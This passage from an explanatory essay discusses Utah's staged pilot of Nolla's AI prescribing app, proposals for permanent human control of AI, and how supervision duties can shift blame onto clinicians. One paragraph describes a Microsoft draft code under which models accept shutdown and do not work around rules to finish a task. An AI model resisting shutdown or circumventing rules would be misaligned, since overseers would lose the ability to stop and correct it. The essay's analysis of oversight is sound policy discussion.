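The evidence also applies only to this list of drugs. According to KSL, Nolla is exploring prescriptions for birth control, and its adviser hopes to treat acne patients from the age of 13. Some contraceptive pills raise the risk of blood clots, which a patient may not notice in time. A good record with creams would be weak evidence that monthly checks were enough for those pills, so Nolla should have to return to stage 1 for them.

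The consumer group Public Citizen objects to staged pilots in general. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), written before the acne pilot began, warned that they make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This is true of Utah's last stage, but the objection is stronger for renewing psychiatric drugs than for acne cream. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that Utah has also recruited outside evaluators for its medical pilots. The evaluators could help check Nolla's figures, since the company has an interest in reaching the next stage.

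### Permanent human control and the problem of blame

Some recent proposals would make human control permanent. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Britain's plan to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

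"Control" could mean that someone can always stop a system, or that someone approves each thing it does. The ability to stop a system is worth keeping even if its record is excellent, because conditions change and nobody can list every hazard in advance. Approving every action takes much more work. If the Compact required it, Utah's physicians would have to approve every acne cream prescription indefinitely, and would have less time for patients with serious diseases.

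Microsoft wants to design its models so that people can stop them. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft code that ranks human control above finishing a task. A model would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Such a model would be easier to supervise, but somebody would still have to notice when to stop it.

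A duty to supervise can also shift blame without making anyone safer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over the Tempe crash. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber's decisions had also contributed to the crash.

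The same could happen in medicine. Each of Nolla's prescriptions carries a clinician's name, but in the last stage most will go out without a clinician seeing them. It is also unclear who would be liable for an AI's mistake. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, said of an earlier Utah pilot that the courts had not worked this out.

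Utah's contract with Nolla addresses part of this problem. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes. This gives Nolla a reason to improve the app instead of relying on its physicians to take the blame. Regulators could go further by requiring any company that relies on human reviewers to measure how many errors the reviewers catch, and to redesign the system or narrow its use if they catch too few.
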